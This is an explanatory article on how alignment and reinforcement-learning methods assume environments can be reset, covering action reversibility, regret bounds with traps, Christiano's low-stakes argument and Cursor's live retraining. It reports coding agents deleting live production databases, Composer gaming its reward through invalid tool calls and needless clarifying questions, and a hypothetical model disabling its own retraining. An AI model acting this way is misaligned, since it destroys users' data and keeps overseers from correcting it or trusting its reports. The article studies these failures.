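# Reset and resampling assumptions in AI alignment methods

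## What can be reset and what cannot

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Many alignment methods depend on repetition. Engineers let a model attempt the same task many times and reinforce the better attempts, overseers compare several answers to one question, and testers run a system thousands of times to see how often it misbehaves. All of these methods need to return to their starting point. A *reset* is any return to an earlier condition, and the reset assumption is that a method can reset as often as it needs to. Resetting a model that only writes text takes almost no effort, but the assumption becomes doubtful once the model can send messages, move money or delete files.

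Suppose a company uses a language model as a customer service agent, meaning that the model carries out tasks over many steps by calling software tools. This operations agent reads customer records, edits draft emails and sends them. It can also delete records, including one that has no other copy. The *environment* is everything outside the model that its actions can change, including people. The *state* is the full condition of the environment at one moment, including which records exist, what each draft contains and what each customer has read. What happens next depends on the state. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state, which in this example is the trained model.

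The agent opens a record, decides that it duplicates another, emails the customer about it and deletes the record. This is a *rollout*, a single run of a policy from a given state, including its actions and their results. The deletion was a mistake, and the company wants to know how likely the agent is to make such mistakes. It could *restart*, restoring everything to how it was at the start of the day. It could also *rewind* to the state the agent had reached just before the deletion, then *resample* by letting the agent choose again from there. The second choice may differ from the first because language models usually pick their words partly at random.

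The literature uses "reset" more loosely. In *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use it to mean rewinding to a state already visited and then resampling continuations from there. This lets them trace differences in outcome to what the model did from that point on.

### The model, the environment and the judge

Putting "everything" back is really three jobs, and they differ a great deal in difficulty.

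The model is easy to reset because its context, the text it has received and produced so far, is data. An engineer can cut off the last twenty lines and run it again. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, call this part of an agent's condition its epistemic state and describe it as always open to rollback. "Always" is a little too strong in practice, because the software that serves a model caches intermediate calculations to save work, and these can outlast the text that produced them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test of seven families of open-weight models in which cached data from an abandoned branch changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Notes that the agent saved to long-term memory can also survive a cut. These are engineering faults, though, and a clean copy of the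 model with an empty cache avoids them.

Cutting the agent's context does not undo the email it sent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets a user restore the conversation, the code, or both. Restoring the code reverses edits that the agent made with its own editing tools, but not changes it made through operating system commands, and normally not changes made outside the session. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering from crashes during agent training, divides the environment into files, running programs and external systems. It restores the files and programs, and keeps the agent away from external systems by running it in a *sandbox*, an isolated copy of an environment in which actions are meant to have no outside effect. The operations agent's employer could likewise take a *snapshot* of its records database, a stored copy that it can load again, but it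 has no snapshot of its customers' inboxes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, observes that outside commitments often cannot literally be undone because the agent does not own them.

A partial reset can be worse than none. If the company rewinds the agent to a point before it sent an email, the agent has no record of the email and may send another. Restoring a saved state cannot take back what a system has already released, which distributed systems engineers call the output commit problem. Ordinary software repeats its requests exactly, so a payment service can recognise the second one as a duplicate. In the *ACRFence* (2026) experiments, restored language-model agents produced requests that differed from the originals, and the duplicate check did not catch them.

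The human judge is part of the environment by the definition above, but needs separate treatment because many alignment methods question a person more than once. A supervisor who has rejected one version of an email reads the next with the old one in mind, and nobody can undo that memory. The company can bring in a colleague who has seen neither version, but this draws a new judge from a population whose members disagree for other reasons. Repeated questions also tire a judge, whatever their content. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, warns that people who must approve every irreversible call end up approving everything when overloaded. Using a model as the judge avoids both problems, since an engineer can clear its context between questions, but its verdicts are only a proxy for a person's.

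### Four kinds of access

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, already has terms for how much resetting a learner may do.

The most permissive form of access lets the learner sample from any state. Theorists call this a generative model, a term unrelated to generative AI. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learner names any state *s* and action *a*, without having to reach *s* itself, and receives a next state drawn independently from the true transition probabilities *P*(· | *s*, *a*). Rewinding is more limited because the learner can return only to states it has already encountered. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) calls this a "local simulator". Restarting is more limited still, since every rollout begins from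 the same state or from a fixed distribution over starting states. In the *single-run setting*, the agent has one continuous history with no resets.

These arrangements differ in what they can reveal about the operations agent and in the resources they require. Suppose the agent reaches the point of deleting a last copy on one working day in 1,000, and the company wants to watch it make that choice 100 times.

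| Access | A question it can answer | Cost of 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from any state | How often would the agent delete a last copy, even in circumstances that no run has reached? | 100 draws |
| Rewinding to visited states | In this situation, which did arise, would another choice have ended better? | About 1,000 runs to get there, then 99 further draws |
| Restarting at a fixed start | How often does a day's work end with a lost record? | About 100,000 runs |
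| Single run | What happened this time? | Not available on demand |

Collecting *n* observations of a state that a run reaches with probability *p* takes *n* runs if the state can be set directly, roughly 1/*p* + *n* if it can be saved once reached and then restored, and *n*/*p* if every run must restart from the beginning. The last figure understates the difficulty of restarting, because in an environment of any size no two runs arrive at exactly the same state, and the observations would have to come from states that look alike. An agent in a single run can still learn from decisions that recur, provided that the early ones do not spoil the conditions for the later ones, as deleting the only copy of a record would.

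Each arrangement in the table can imitate the ones below it. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also study an arrangement outside this ordering, in which the learner can start from a prepared distribution of useful states. Neither this arrangement nor rewinding can imitate the other.

It also matters whether a method needs to rewind only during training or after deployment too. Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) prove in *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* that rewinding makes some problems learnable under weaker assumptions. They let the learner rewind during training but aim for a final policy that runs without rewinding. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, also rewinds during play, trying out continuations on a simulated board before it commits to a move. A company could let the operations agent rewind throughout training and still have no way to offer rewinds once the agent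 is deployed.

Researchers do not fully agree on which reset assumption fits the real world. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) describes restart-only access as a match for real-world learning. That seems too generous, because returning to the start is still a reset. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats real-world learning as continual, without episodes, which is closer to the situation of a company that cannot return to an earlier point in time.

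### Four classes of action

How much a missing reset matters depends on what the agent did. Zhai and colleagues sort actions by what it takes to undo them, and the operations agent has one of each kind. Reading a record is *read-only* and leaves the environment as it was. Editing a draft is a *reversible action*, because someone can undo its effect exactly. Sending an email is a *compensable action*: nobody can undo it, but a correction can make the result acceptable at some cost. Deleting the only copy of a record is an *irreversible action*, whose effect nobody can either undo or acceptably compensate. (Zhai and colleagues call the read-only class "idempotent" and define it by the rule that doing the action twice equals doing it once. Deleting a file passes that test too, so "read-only" is the safer name.)

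All of these labels are less reliable than they look, including the one for reading. Zhai and colleagues list fetching a web page among the harmless actions, but a request sends information out as well as bringing it in. If the agent looks up a customer's home address on an outside mapping site, the site's operator now has the address, and no later step can take it back. Metere lists network contact with a named host as a side effect, which seems the better choice, even though nothing on the company's own disks has changed.

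An edit is reversible only while the old version still exists and nobody has acted on the new one. If a scheduled job emails the draft at noon, restoring the old version at one o'clock doesn't undo the email. Metere therefore classifies a change as reversible or irreversible by the route it takes. A file write counts as reversible if it passes through a buffer from which the software running the agent can roll it back, but the same write counts as irreversible if it bypasses that buffer.

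Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable, while Metere treats it as irreversible, because they apply different tests. Metere asks whether the software can restore the earlier state by itself, which it cannot do once an email is sent. Zhai and colleagues require only that the result be acceptable afterwards, which depends on the email. If the email gave a wrong delivery date, a second message can correct it well enough, even if the customer has read the first. If it contained another customer's bank details, a second message can add an apology but cannot undo the disclosure.

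A deletion that seems irreversible can turn out to be compensable, as one did in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live database and the attached backups in a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. Railway acknowledges in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, that the call took effect at once and could not be undone, while the same deletion made from its dashboard had a 48-hour grace period. Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). The deletion was still not reversible, because recovering the data could not undo the outage, which Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*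 put at 30 hours. Railway has since extended the grace period to calls like this one, so such deletions can now be reversed for 48 hours, after which they may be irreversible.

In July, the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) described a Claude Opus 5 agent that destroyed a live database after mistaking it for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data.

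Whether an action can be reversed depends on the circumstances in which it is taken, so a list of tool names is not enough to classify actions. This complicates any approach that relies on classifying them in advance, including the argument by Zhai and colleagues that the share of reversible actions limits how flexible an agent can be.

### Two assumptions that travel with it

The reset assumption requires only that someone can return to a state *s* and sample again from there. Test reports often confuse it with two separate assumptions: that states come up about as often in testing as in deployment, and that a simulator's probabilities for what follows an action are close to the true *P*(· | *s*, *a*).

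An environment can lack any one of three properties (being resettable, accurate or representative) while having the other two. A company might snapshot its whole system and replay January's cases perfectly, but customers in December may write about other things. It might build a mock mail server that resets in a second but never produces an angry reply. The live system is as accurate and representative as possible, but nobody can reset it.

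*ReLiveGym* (2026) shows that a test can have some of the three without the others. It runs agents through weeks of recorded real-world changes, which unfold at their own pace whether or not the agent is watching. Testers can replay the recording at will, and the events in it really happened. But the recording does not react to the agent, which is fine for an agent that monitors the news and poor for one whose emails would get replies. A more faithful simulator would help test the email agent, but it would not help a method that needs to rewind the live system.

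### Why nobody mentions it

In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) are unusual in stating outright that their method assumes resets. They note that with generative models, the ability to reset "comes for free". In text generation, the state is just the prompt and the partial sentence so far. Adding a word changes the state deterministically, and feeding an earlier partial sentence to the model again restores it. Resetting is nearly as easy in games, because a program can save the position. Go-Explore, an algorithm built on returning to saved positions, beat the best agents trained without such returns by a wide margin at the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. People who work on text or games have little reason to state the assumption, because it always holds in their work.

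Roboticists noticed the reset assumption sooner because they had to reset physical machines. *Leave no Trace* (2017) points out that starting a new episode in robotics requires a hard-coded routine or human intervention. Code can also rely on resets that the theory does not require. *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes one continuous lifetime as in some sense the default setting of the standard formulation, though benchmarks study it less often. According to *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the widely used soft actor-critic algorithm does not in principle require episodes, but most implementations reset explicitly, and removing the resets led to failure on hard tasks. An algorithm's description is therefore not enough to show whether it needs resets in practice.

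Language-model agents come from the text side of this history. During training, sandboxes like Belayer's preserve the free reset by isolating agents from the outside world. On deployment, the company connects real mailboxes and records, which ends the free reset even though the model and the description of the method haven't changed. Tools for handling this are still limited. Of the 435 works that *Always-On Agents* coded, 27 expose any rollback mechanism. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviews newer systems that log outside effects and record how to compensate for them, and finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already occurred.

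## Learning guarantees that assume errors can be made good

Reinforcement learning theory has many proofs that an algorithm will eventually do well, and most of them are about regret. *Regret* is the expected reward a learner loses by comparison with a reference policy, usually the best one there is, when both run for *T* steps from the same starting state. Some regret is expected, since the learner has to find out things that the reference policy already takes into account. A *no-regret* guarantee means only that total regret grows more slowly than *T*, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If total regret is √*T*, for example, the average loss is 0.1 per step after 100 steps and 0.001 after a million.

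Under such a guarantee, the learner may make any number of early mistakes, because later good behaviour outweighs them. This requires the mistakes to stop causing harm at some point.

### Heaven or Hell

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small example to show what happens when errors can't be made good. An agent starts in a state with two actions, neither of which it has tried. One leads to Heaven, where it receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. The other leads to Hell, where the reward is always 0. Hell is a *trap*, a state (or set of states) with permanently low reward that the agent can enter but not leave.

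No learner can guarantee a good result here. Suppose two environments differ only in which action leads where. The learner can't tell them apart before its first choice, so it picks action 1 with the same probability *p* in both. Its expected regret is *p*(*T* − 1) if action 1 leads to Hell and (1 − *p*)(*T* − 1) if action 1 leads to Heaven. These add up to *T* − 1, so at least one of them is (*T* − 1)/2 or more. Over a million steps, the learner can expect to lose about half a million units of reward or more in one of the environments, and a longer run makes the loss bigger. A cleverer algorithm doesn't help, because the learner can't find out which environment it is in until after it has chosen.

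Avoiding untested actions can also lead to large regret. Suppose the operations agent from the previous section can keep filing records as usual, which earns ½ per step, or switch to an untested migration tool. The tool will either speed up all later work, earning 1 per step, or corrupt the only copies of the records, earning 0. If the agent switches at step τ, its regret is τ/2 when the tool is good and (*T* − τ)/2 when the tool is bad. These sum to *T*/2 whatever τ is, so in one of the two cases the agent has regret of at least *T*/4.

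Real agents are rarely this ignorant. A language model, for example, has read a lot about deleted databases before it gets access to one. But that information comes from outside the learning problem. So does help from a *mentor*, a trusted human or system that shows the agent what to do when asked. Plaut and colleagues go on to prove guarantees for agents with a mentor, but most of the literature uses neither source of information. According to them, nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. This assumption takes several forms, some much easier to spot than others.

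### Restarting the environment

The most visible form of this assumption is a periodic restart. If Heaven or Hell restarts every *H* steps, a learner that picks the wrong action loses *H* − 1 units in the first episode and nothing afterwards. Because *H* does not grow with *T*, the average loss goes to zero as *T* grows.

The same thing happens in larger problems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the best achievable worst-case regret with restarts as of order √(*HSAT*), where *H* is the number of steps between restarts, *S* the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *T* the total number of steps. For a toy version of the operations agent with 50 states, 4 actions and a restart every 100 steps, the formula gives a regret of about 141,000 over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. That is 14% of the most the agent could have earned. Over 100 million steps,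 the regret is 1.4 million, or 1.4%.

These figures apply only if the environment restarts. Starting a fresh session every morning resets only the agent's context, so the state it begins in still depends on everything it did before, while the proof requires every episode to begin from the same distribution of states. Some papers state this assumption explicitly. *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023), for example, studies a single stream of experience and states that the learner has a reset action that returns it to a randomly drawn initial state, so readers can check whether their own system has one. The same assumption is easy to miss when an algorithm's pseudocode simply says "for each episode".

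Restarts also do not settle how many irreversible errors the learner makes along the way. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers a learner that gets several starts in an environment with traps, which are regions it cannot leave, and conjectures that expected regret is at least proportional to the number of traps. That would fit the intuition that a learner with no other information has to fall into each trap about once to identify it. This does no harm on a mock mail server, but on a live system it would mean about one real incident for every kind of irreversible mistake.

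### Assuming a way back

When the agent can't be restarted, theorists usually assume that it can find its own way back. Their standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process, a set of states and actions with fixed probabilities for what follows each action. *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines such a process as *communicating* if, from any state, suitable actions give the agent some chance of reaching any other. Its *diameter*, *D*, is the expected time to get from one state to another by the quickest route, for the pair of states where this takes longest. In a communicating environment, the agent can get out of any bad state. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) write that "there is no such thing as real danger" in ergodic environments, their name for ones where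 the agent can always get from any state to any other. The assumption remains common, and *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) calls it "standard" in its first sentence.

The diameter shows how much these guarantees depend on the assumption that errors can be made good. *Regret Bounds for Discounted MDPs* (Liu and Su, 2020) reports two classic results by Jaksch and colleagues. No algorithm can guarantee regret below the order of √(*DSAT*), and a known algorithm achieves about *DS*√(*AT*). The first expression is the restart formula with *D* in place of *H*, so a slow way back adds about as much regret as a long wait for the next restart. For the toy agent with 50 states, 4 actions and a diameter of 100 steps, the second expression exceeds *T* until the run passes 100 million steps. Until then the bound guarantees nothing, because an agent that can earn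 at most 1 per step can't lose more than *T*. Both expressions grow without limit as the way back gets longer, and *D* is infinite when there is a trap.

Even when an agent can recover from an error, recovery can take too long to be useful. Liu and Su describe two regions joined by a corridor of *N* states, with a penalty of one unit for crossing each state. The agent starts in the poorer region. With unlimited time it should cross, but if it has no more than *N* steps left, it should stay where it is. By the same reasoning, a company whose agent will run for a year should treat an error that takes ten years to recover from as permanent.

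Taken literally, the communicating assumption is false of nearly everything an agent does outside a simulator, since no sequence of actions can undo a customer's having read an email. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* offers a better test. It notes that an irreversible change needn't be bad and may even be the aim, as when someone stirs cream into coffee. It calls an environment *irrecoverable* only if the regions that the agent cannot move between differ in the best long-run average reward they allow. This is close to the previous section's distinction between compensable and irreversible actions. Assuming recoverability in this sense is fairly reasonable when an agent sends emails, but not when it could destroy the last copy of something.

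*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) relaxes the usual condition by allowing states that the agent can never reach or can never return to. Its extension to several separate regions still assumes that the agent can get back to its initial state from any other state in its own region. Despite the "non-communicating" in the title, the guarantee therefore doesn't hold if the agent can fall into Hell.

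### Grading the agent where it stands

The assumption is least visible when it is built into the definition of regret. One can compare the learner, at each step, with the best that anyone could do *from the learner's current state*, rather than with a reference policy that follows its own trajectory. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* (2020) defines regret as the sum over all steps of *V∗*(*s_t*) − *V^π*(*s_t*), where *V∗*(*s_t*) is the most future reward obtainable from the current state *s_t* and *V^π*(*s_t*) is what the learner's own policy will obtain from there. Both values discount the future by multiplying a reward *n* steps away by γ^*n*, with γ a little below 1.

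Under this measure, with γ = 0.99, an agent that goes to Hell loses 99 units of discounted reward at the first step. The best policy would go to Heaven, which is worth 0.99/(1 − 0.99) = 99, while the agent's choice is worth 0. From the second step on, the agent is in Hell, where even the best policy earns 0, so it loses nothing more. After a million steps its total loss is still 99, an average of about 0.0001 per step, and the agent counts as a no-regret learner. A reference policy that went to Heaven would have earned 999,999 more units over the same period.

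The people who use this measure know that it counts an agent in Hell as a success. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs* notes that an agent may enter bad states in its first few steps and get stuck there without a restart, so the paper's guarantee does not ensure a good policy. It calls this a fundamental limitation. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) had already made the same point in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, which studies agents whose loss, measured from wherever they have got to, tends to zero over time. They note that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately walked into a "hell" it could not escape. They think this is probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. People tend to omit this caveat when they later cite such a theorem as evidence that an algorithm learns safely without resets.

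The measure compares the learner only with what is still possible, which is a fair way to assess learning but a poor way to decide whether to deploy the learner. Plaut and colleagues show the difference by splitting full regret into two parts. The action-based part is the immediate reward an agent loses by acting worse than the reference policy would in the same state. The state-based part is what it loses by being in worse states. In Heaven or Hell, the whole loss of *T* − 1 is state-based.

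Cohen and colleagues prove that this kind of guarantee can drive an agent into traps. They consider an agent that is certain to approach optimal behaviour, measured from its own position, in any environment a computer could simulate, and they assume that the agent cannot get near-maximal reward forever. Such an agent can never rule out that some long, strange sequence of actions would lead to something better, so to keep its guarantee it must go on trying everything, infinitely often. If the environment keeps giving it opportunities to destroy itself, each of which succeeds at least 1% of the time when tried, its chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000. They prove that, with probability 1, either the agent is eventually destroyed or such opportunities eventually stop arising. They call the second outcome being incapacitated, because an advanced agent with no means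 of destroying itself has probably lost the means to do much else.

This result means that we cannot expect a learner, however thorough it is, to work out for itself which actions to avoid. It is not a forecast about today's language-model agents, which have strong expectations about the world and have no guarantee of this kind.

### Christiano's low-stakes argument

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has proposed limiting how much harm any one decision can do. This keeps the single-run setting and the full comparison with a reference policy, without assuming that the system can restart or recover from mistakes. A situation is *low stakes* if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the model starts to behave badly, its developers train it on what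 it did wrong, and the damage in the meantime is tolerable.

Formally, a system makes decisions *y_0*, *y_1*, ..., *y_T*. The reference policy is an aligned model, which would make decision *y∗_t* at step *t*. Christiano defines *U_t*(*y*) as the expected utility if the system outputs *y* at step *t* and is aligned at every later step. Utility covers everything people care about over the whole period, including any losses earlier decisions have already caused.

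The first premise is that the stakes are bounded. Let ρ be the largest amount by which *U_t*(*y*) can differ between two possible outputs at the same step, in any situation the agent might get into, including those created by its own earlier errors. Deleting one of three copies of a record may do almost no harm, but a model that makes this mistake once will probably repeat it with the other two, and the loss from deleting the last copy determines ρ.

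Let *k* be the retraining delay, counted in decisions, such that developers can train the model on all the data up to step *t* before it makes decision *t* + *k*. Christiano also assumes that the developers have a perfect objective, meaning that they can compute *U_t*(*y*) exactly, or at least estimate it without bias. He makes this very strong assumption deliberately, to show that a good objective would be enough if the stakes were low.

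The rest is bookkeeping. Compare *U_t*(*y_t*) with *U_{t+1}*(*y∗_{t+1}*). The first is the value of a history in which the system's actual decisions stand up to step *t* and an aligned model takes over afterwards. The second describes the same history, with the aligned model making decision *t* + 1. The two are therefore equal (on average, if chance plays a part in what happens between the steps). Three decisions are enough to see the pattern:

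| Decision | If an aligned model takes over now, *U_t*(*y∗_t*) | If it takes over after the actual decision, *U_t*(*y_t*) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 97 | 3 |
| 1 | 97 | 97 | 0 |
| 2 | 97 | 92 | 5 |

An aligned model in charge throughout would have achieved 100, and the system's actual decisions achieved 92. The losses in the last column add up to the same 8, because each row begins at the value where the previous row ended. In general, all the intermediate terms cancel:

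*U_0*(*y∗_0*) − *U_T*(*y_T*) = the sum over all *t* of [*U_t*(*y∗_t*) − *U_t*(*y_t*)]

The left side is the system's lifetime regret, and the right side lists one-step losses, each at most ρ.

This equation holds whether or not errors can be undone. In Heaven or Hell, the first loss on the list is *T* − 1 and all the others are zero. Like the measure that evaluates an agent from its current state, the sum evaluates each decision from the state the system has actually reached. But it assigns the full, undiscounted loss from a decision to the step that caused it, so entering Hell produces a very large ρ.

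To get from the equation to a guarantee, Christiano needs a learner whose losses add up slowly. Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each batch of examples in the direction that would have reduced its loss. When the loss function is convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with no separate dips to get stuck in), the total loss exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most the order of √*T*, which is a classic result. Scaling the losses by ρ scales this bound by ρ, and Christiano allows a further factor of *k* for the delay. The goal is a total loss that exceeds an aligned model's by at most the order of ρ*k*√*T*. Christiano works through only the case *k* = 1 and expects longer delays to be basically the same.

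Whether this bound is informative depends on how much can be lost in a single decision. Ignoring constants, suppose that each decision can cause a loss of at most 1 unit, that retraining takes effect after 100 decisions and that the system makes a million decisions. The bound is then 1 × 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 units. If about a million units are at stake in total, the system loses at most a tenth of them. If a single decision can instead cause a loss of up to 1,000 units, the bound becomes 100 million, which doesn't rule out losing all million units. More decisions would help in principle, because the bound grows more slowly than the number of decisions. But offsetting a thousandfold increase in ρ takes a millionfold increase in *T*, even if the value at stake grows in proportion to *T*, and a company whose system can take a dangerous enough action won't survive that long.

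The factor *k* makes the bound looser than necessary. If we treat all the decisions between two rounds of retraining as one large decision, there are *T*/*k* of these, each worth up to *k*ρ, so the bound is *k*ρ√(*T*/*k*), or ρ√(*kT*). This lowers the bound from 100,000 units to 10,000 in the first example. In the second it is 10 million, which still rules nothing out. The important quantity in both versions is ρ*k*, the damage the system can do before anyone corrects it.

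The reliance on convexity is a bigger gap, because the loss functions of neural networks aren't convex and no comparable theorem covers them. Christiano argues heuristically that if gradient descent fails to find the best network, that hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the right comparison is with the best model that training can find. A satisfactory alignment method would also have to explain why the aligned model isn't much harder to find than the unaligned one. Christiano says that the experiments known at the time fit this picture, and offers to revise the view if later ones don't. This seems a reasonable bet about average performance, but it isn't a proof, and a company that quotes the √*T* bound for a neural network is relying on that bet.

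The argument works without returning the environment to an earlier state, on the condition that it remains possible to change the model and that being in a slightly worse state is only slightly more harmful. Some safety arguments for debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge, depend on the same condition.

### A live training loop at Cursor

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, retrains a deployed model called Composer in cycles of about five hours. (Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026.) Retraining a deployed model this quickly used to be mostly a thought experiment. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, tests the new version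 for regressions, and releases it.

Cursor normally trains Composer in simulated coding environments, which it can restore at will. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but its user is much harder to simulate. This is partly why Cursor trains on interactions with real users, even though it can't reset them.

In A/B tests, which give different users different versions, the real-time training of Composer 1.5 raised the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase by 2.28%. It also reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. These modest gains are relative to another version of Composer. Measuring regret in Christiano's sense would require comparing Composer with an aligned model, which nobody has.

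The two failures that Jackson and colleagues report are more informative. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which its model, Composer, made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never earned a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as negative examples. In the second failure, the reward depended partly on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits began to fall, and would have gone on falling steeply, but Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

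On a charitable reading, the low-stakes argument applies here. The errors were frequent, visible and minor, and the developers corrected them before they did lasting harm. Jackson and colleagues make a similar case: a hack that would pass a benchmark is less likely to satisfy real users who are trying to get things done, so each attempted hack reveals a bug to the developers.

But the retraining produced these errors rather than correcting them. Each update moved the model further towards what the reward measured, and a shorter cycle would have moved it there sooner. The assumption of a perfect objective had failed, and to repair the objective, people had to notice something odd in a chart and rewrite the reward. The delay that matters for such mistakes is therefore the time until a person notices, understands and fixes the problem, and the five-hour cycle begins only after that.

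Even for ordinary mistakes, five hours is a long delay, because *k* measures delay in decisions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives figures for an earlier loop at the same company, which trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. That model handles over 400 million requests a day, and a cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, so *k* is between about 25 and 33 million. Suppose *k* is 25 million, each bad suggestion counts as one unit of loss, and the system runs for a year, handling about 146 billion requests. Christiano's version of the bound is then roughly 9.6 trillion units, far more than the number of requests. The batched version is 1.9 billion, or 1.3% of the requests, which is at least informative.

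The loop for edit suggestions is about as low-stakes as a deployed system gets. The user sees each suggestion before accepting it, and a bad one is only a moment's distraction. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Composer's mistakes can do more harm because it runs commands. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database did it in a single call, and no retraining schedule is fast enough to correct a model before a call ends.

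### Disabled correction and late discovery

Suppose that at step 10,000 of a million, the model changes a setting that stops its own retraining. This decision may not appear in ρ as a large loss, because *U_t*(*y*) assumes that the system is aligned at every step after *t*, and an aligned model would notice the broken pipeline and report it. Measured that way, the decision does very little harm. The failure appears in *k* instead, because the actual model goes on making decisions that nobody corrects. If each can lose up to ρ, the loss over the remaining 990,000 steps can reach 990,000ρ, so the √*T* bound no longer holds even though no single decision was high stakes.

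Christiano's condition excludes this case because it requires that AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize control of resources from people. So the example doesn't refute the argument, but it shows that one of the premises is a demanding safety property. Someone has to secure it by other means, for instance by keeping the training pipeline out of the model's reach. That is hard when the model's own behaviour generates the training data. Composer's broken tool calls removed its failures from the data without changing any settings, and Cursor's account contains no evidence that Composer intended to escape correction.

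Discovering errors late increases *k*. Suppose the operations agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, each worth at most one unit, and is retrained every five hours. Then *k* is about 200, and the batched bound over a million decisions is around 14,000 units. But if the agent sometimes includes one customer's details in another customer's email, and complaints take 90 days to arrive, *k* for this kind of error is 90,000, even though retraining is just as frequent. The bound is then 300,000 units, nearly a third of the total at stake. If nobody ever complains, *k* has no finite value.

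Christiano acknowledges that the right decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He proposes a weaker target, which is that the system should do as well as an aligned model *in expectation*, judged by what is known when it acts. An overseer who can see at once that the email contains the wrong details doesn't need to wait for the complaint. This brings the delay back to five hours, but the guarantee is then limited by the overseer's foresight. Cursor's measure of whether an edit stays in the codebase has the same weakness, since an edit that introduces a security hole also stays if nobody notices the hole.

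The delay before feedback will probably grow. Jackson and colleagues say Composer's users currently respond within an hour of an edit. They expect future agents to work in the background on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours or less often. The feedback will be clearer because users will be judging a finished result, but the agent will have done more by then.

Christiano answers such objections by treating low stakes as a subproblem, not a description of the world. The full alignment problem includes both finding a good objective and avoiding catastrophes, and the low-stakes condition isolates the first part. That part is no harder than the whole problem, so a researcher who gets stuck on it would have got stuck on the whole anyway, and solving it would be real progress. It is also easier to state, because nobody yet knows quite how to formulate the part about catastrophes.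 Christiano doesn't think low stakes guarantees safety, because even if every large change takes thousands of small steps, things can still go badly wrong if people don't understand what the steps add up to.

That is a good reason for a researcher to work on the low-stakes case, but it gives a company no reason to believe that its own case is low-stakes. The bound is useful to the company only once ρ*k* is small, and the company makes it small mostly with backups, permissions and delays. For example, Railway extended its 48-hour grace period to deletions made by agents, which lowered the stakes of those deletions more than any improvement in the agent's learning algorithm could have.

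## Training that compares several continuations of one state

A grace period on deletions limits the damage from a single error. Many training methods need more from the environment, because they learn by comparing the results of several continuations of one state. Each comparison requires a restart or a rewind.

### Why one sample is not enough

Suppose a learner checks its prediction that a state is worth 0. The outcome is worth +1 or −1 with equal chance, say because a customer either renews a contract or cancels it. The average outcome is 0, so the prediction is exactly right and the true error is 0. But each visit to the state gives only one outcome, so the measured error is either +1 or −1, and its square is always 1. The average squared error is therefore still 1 after a million visits.

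The average squared error from single samples equals the squared true error plus the variance of the outcome. Theorists call this the double-sampling problem because a second sample solves it. The learner draws two outcomes independently from the same state, computes the error for each and multiplies the errors. For example, if errors of +1 and −1 are equally likely, the true error is 0. The product is +1 when the two outcomes agree and −1 when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the product averages 0, which matches the squared true error.

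The extra variance matters because it depends on the predictions. Suppose the learner also has to predict the value of the two outcomes, and predicts +*c* for a renewal and −*c* for a cancellation, where the true values are +1 and −1. The single-sample measure is then *c*² at the first state and (1 − *c*)² at the second. The total is smallest at *c* = ½, so a learner that minimises this measure will predict half the true value for both outcomes.

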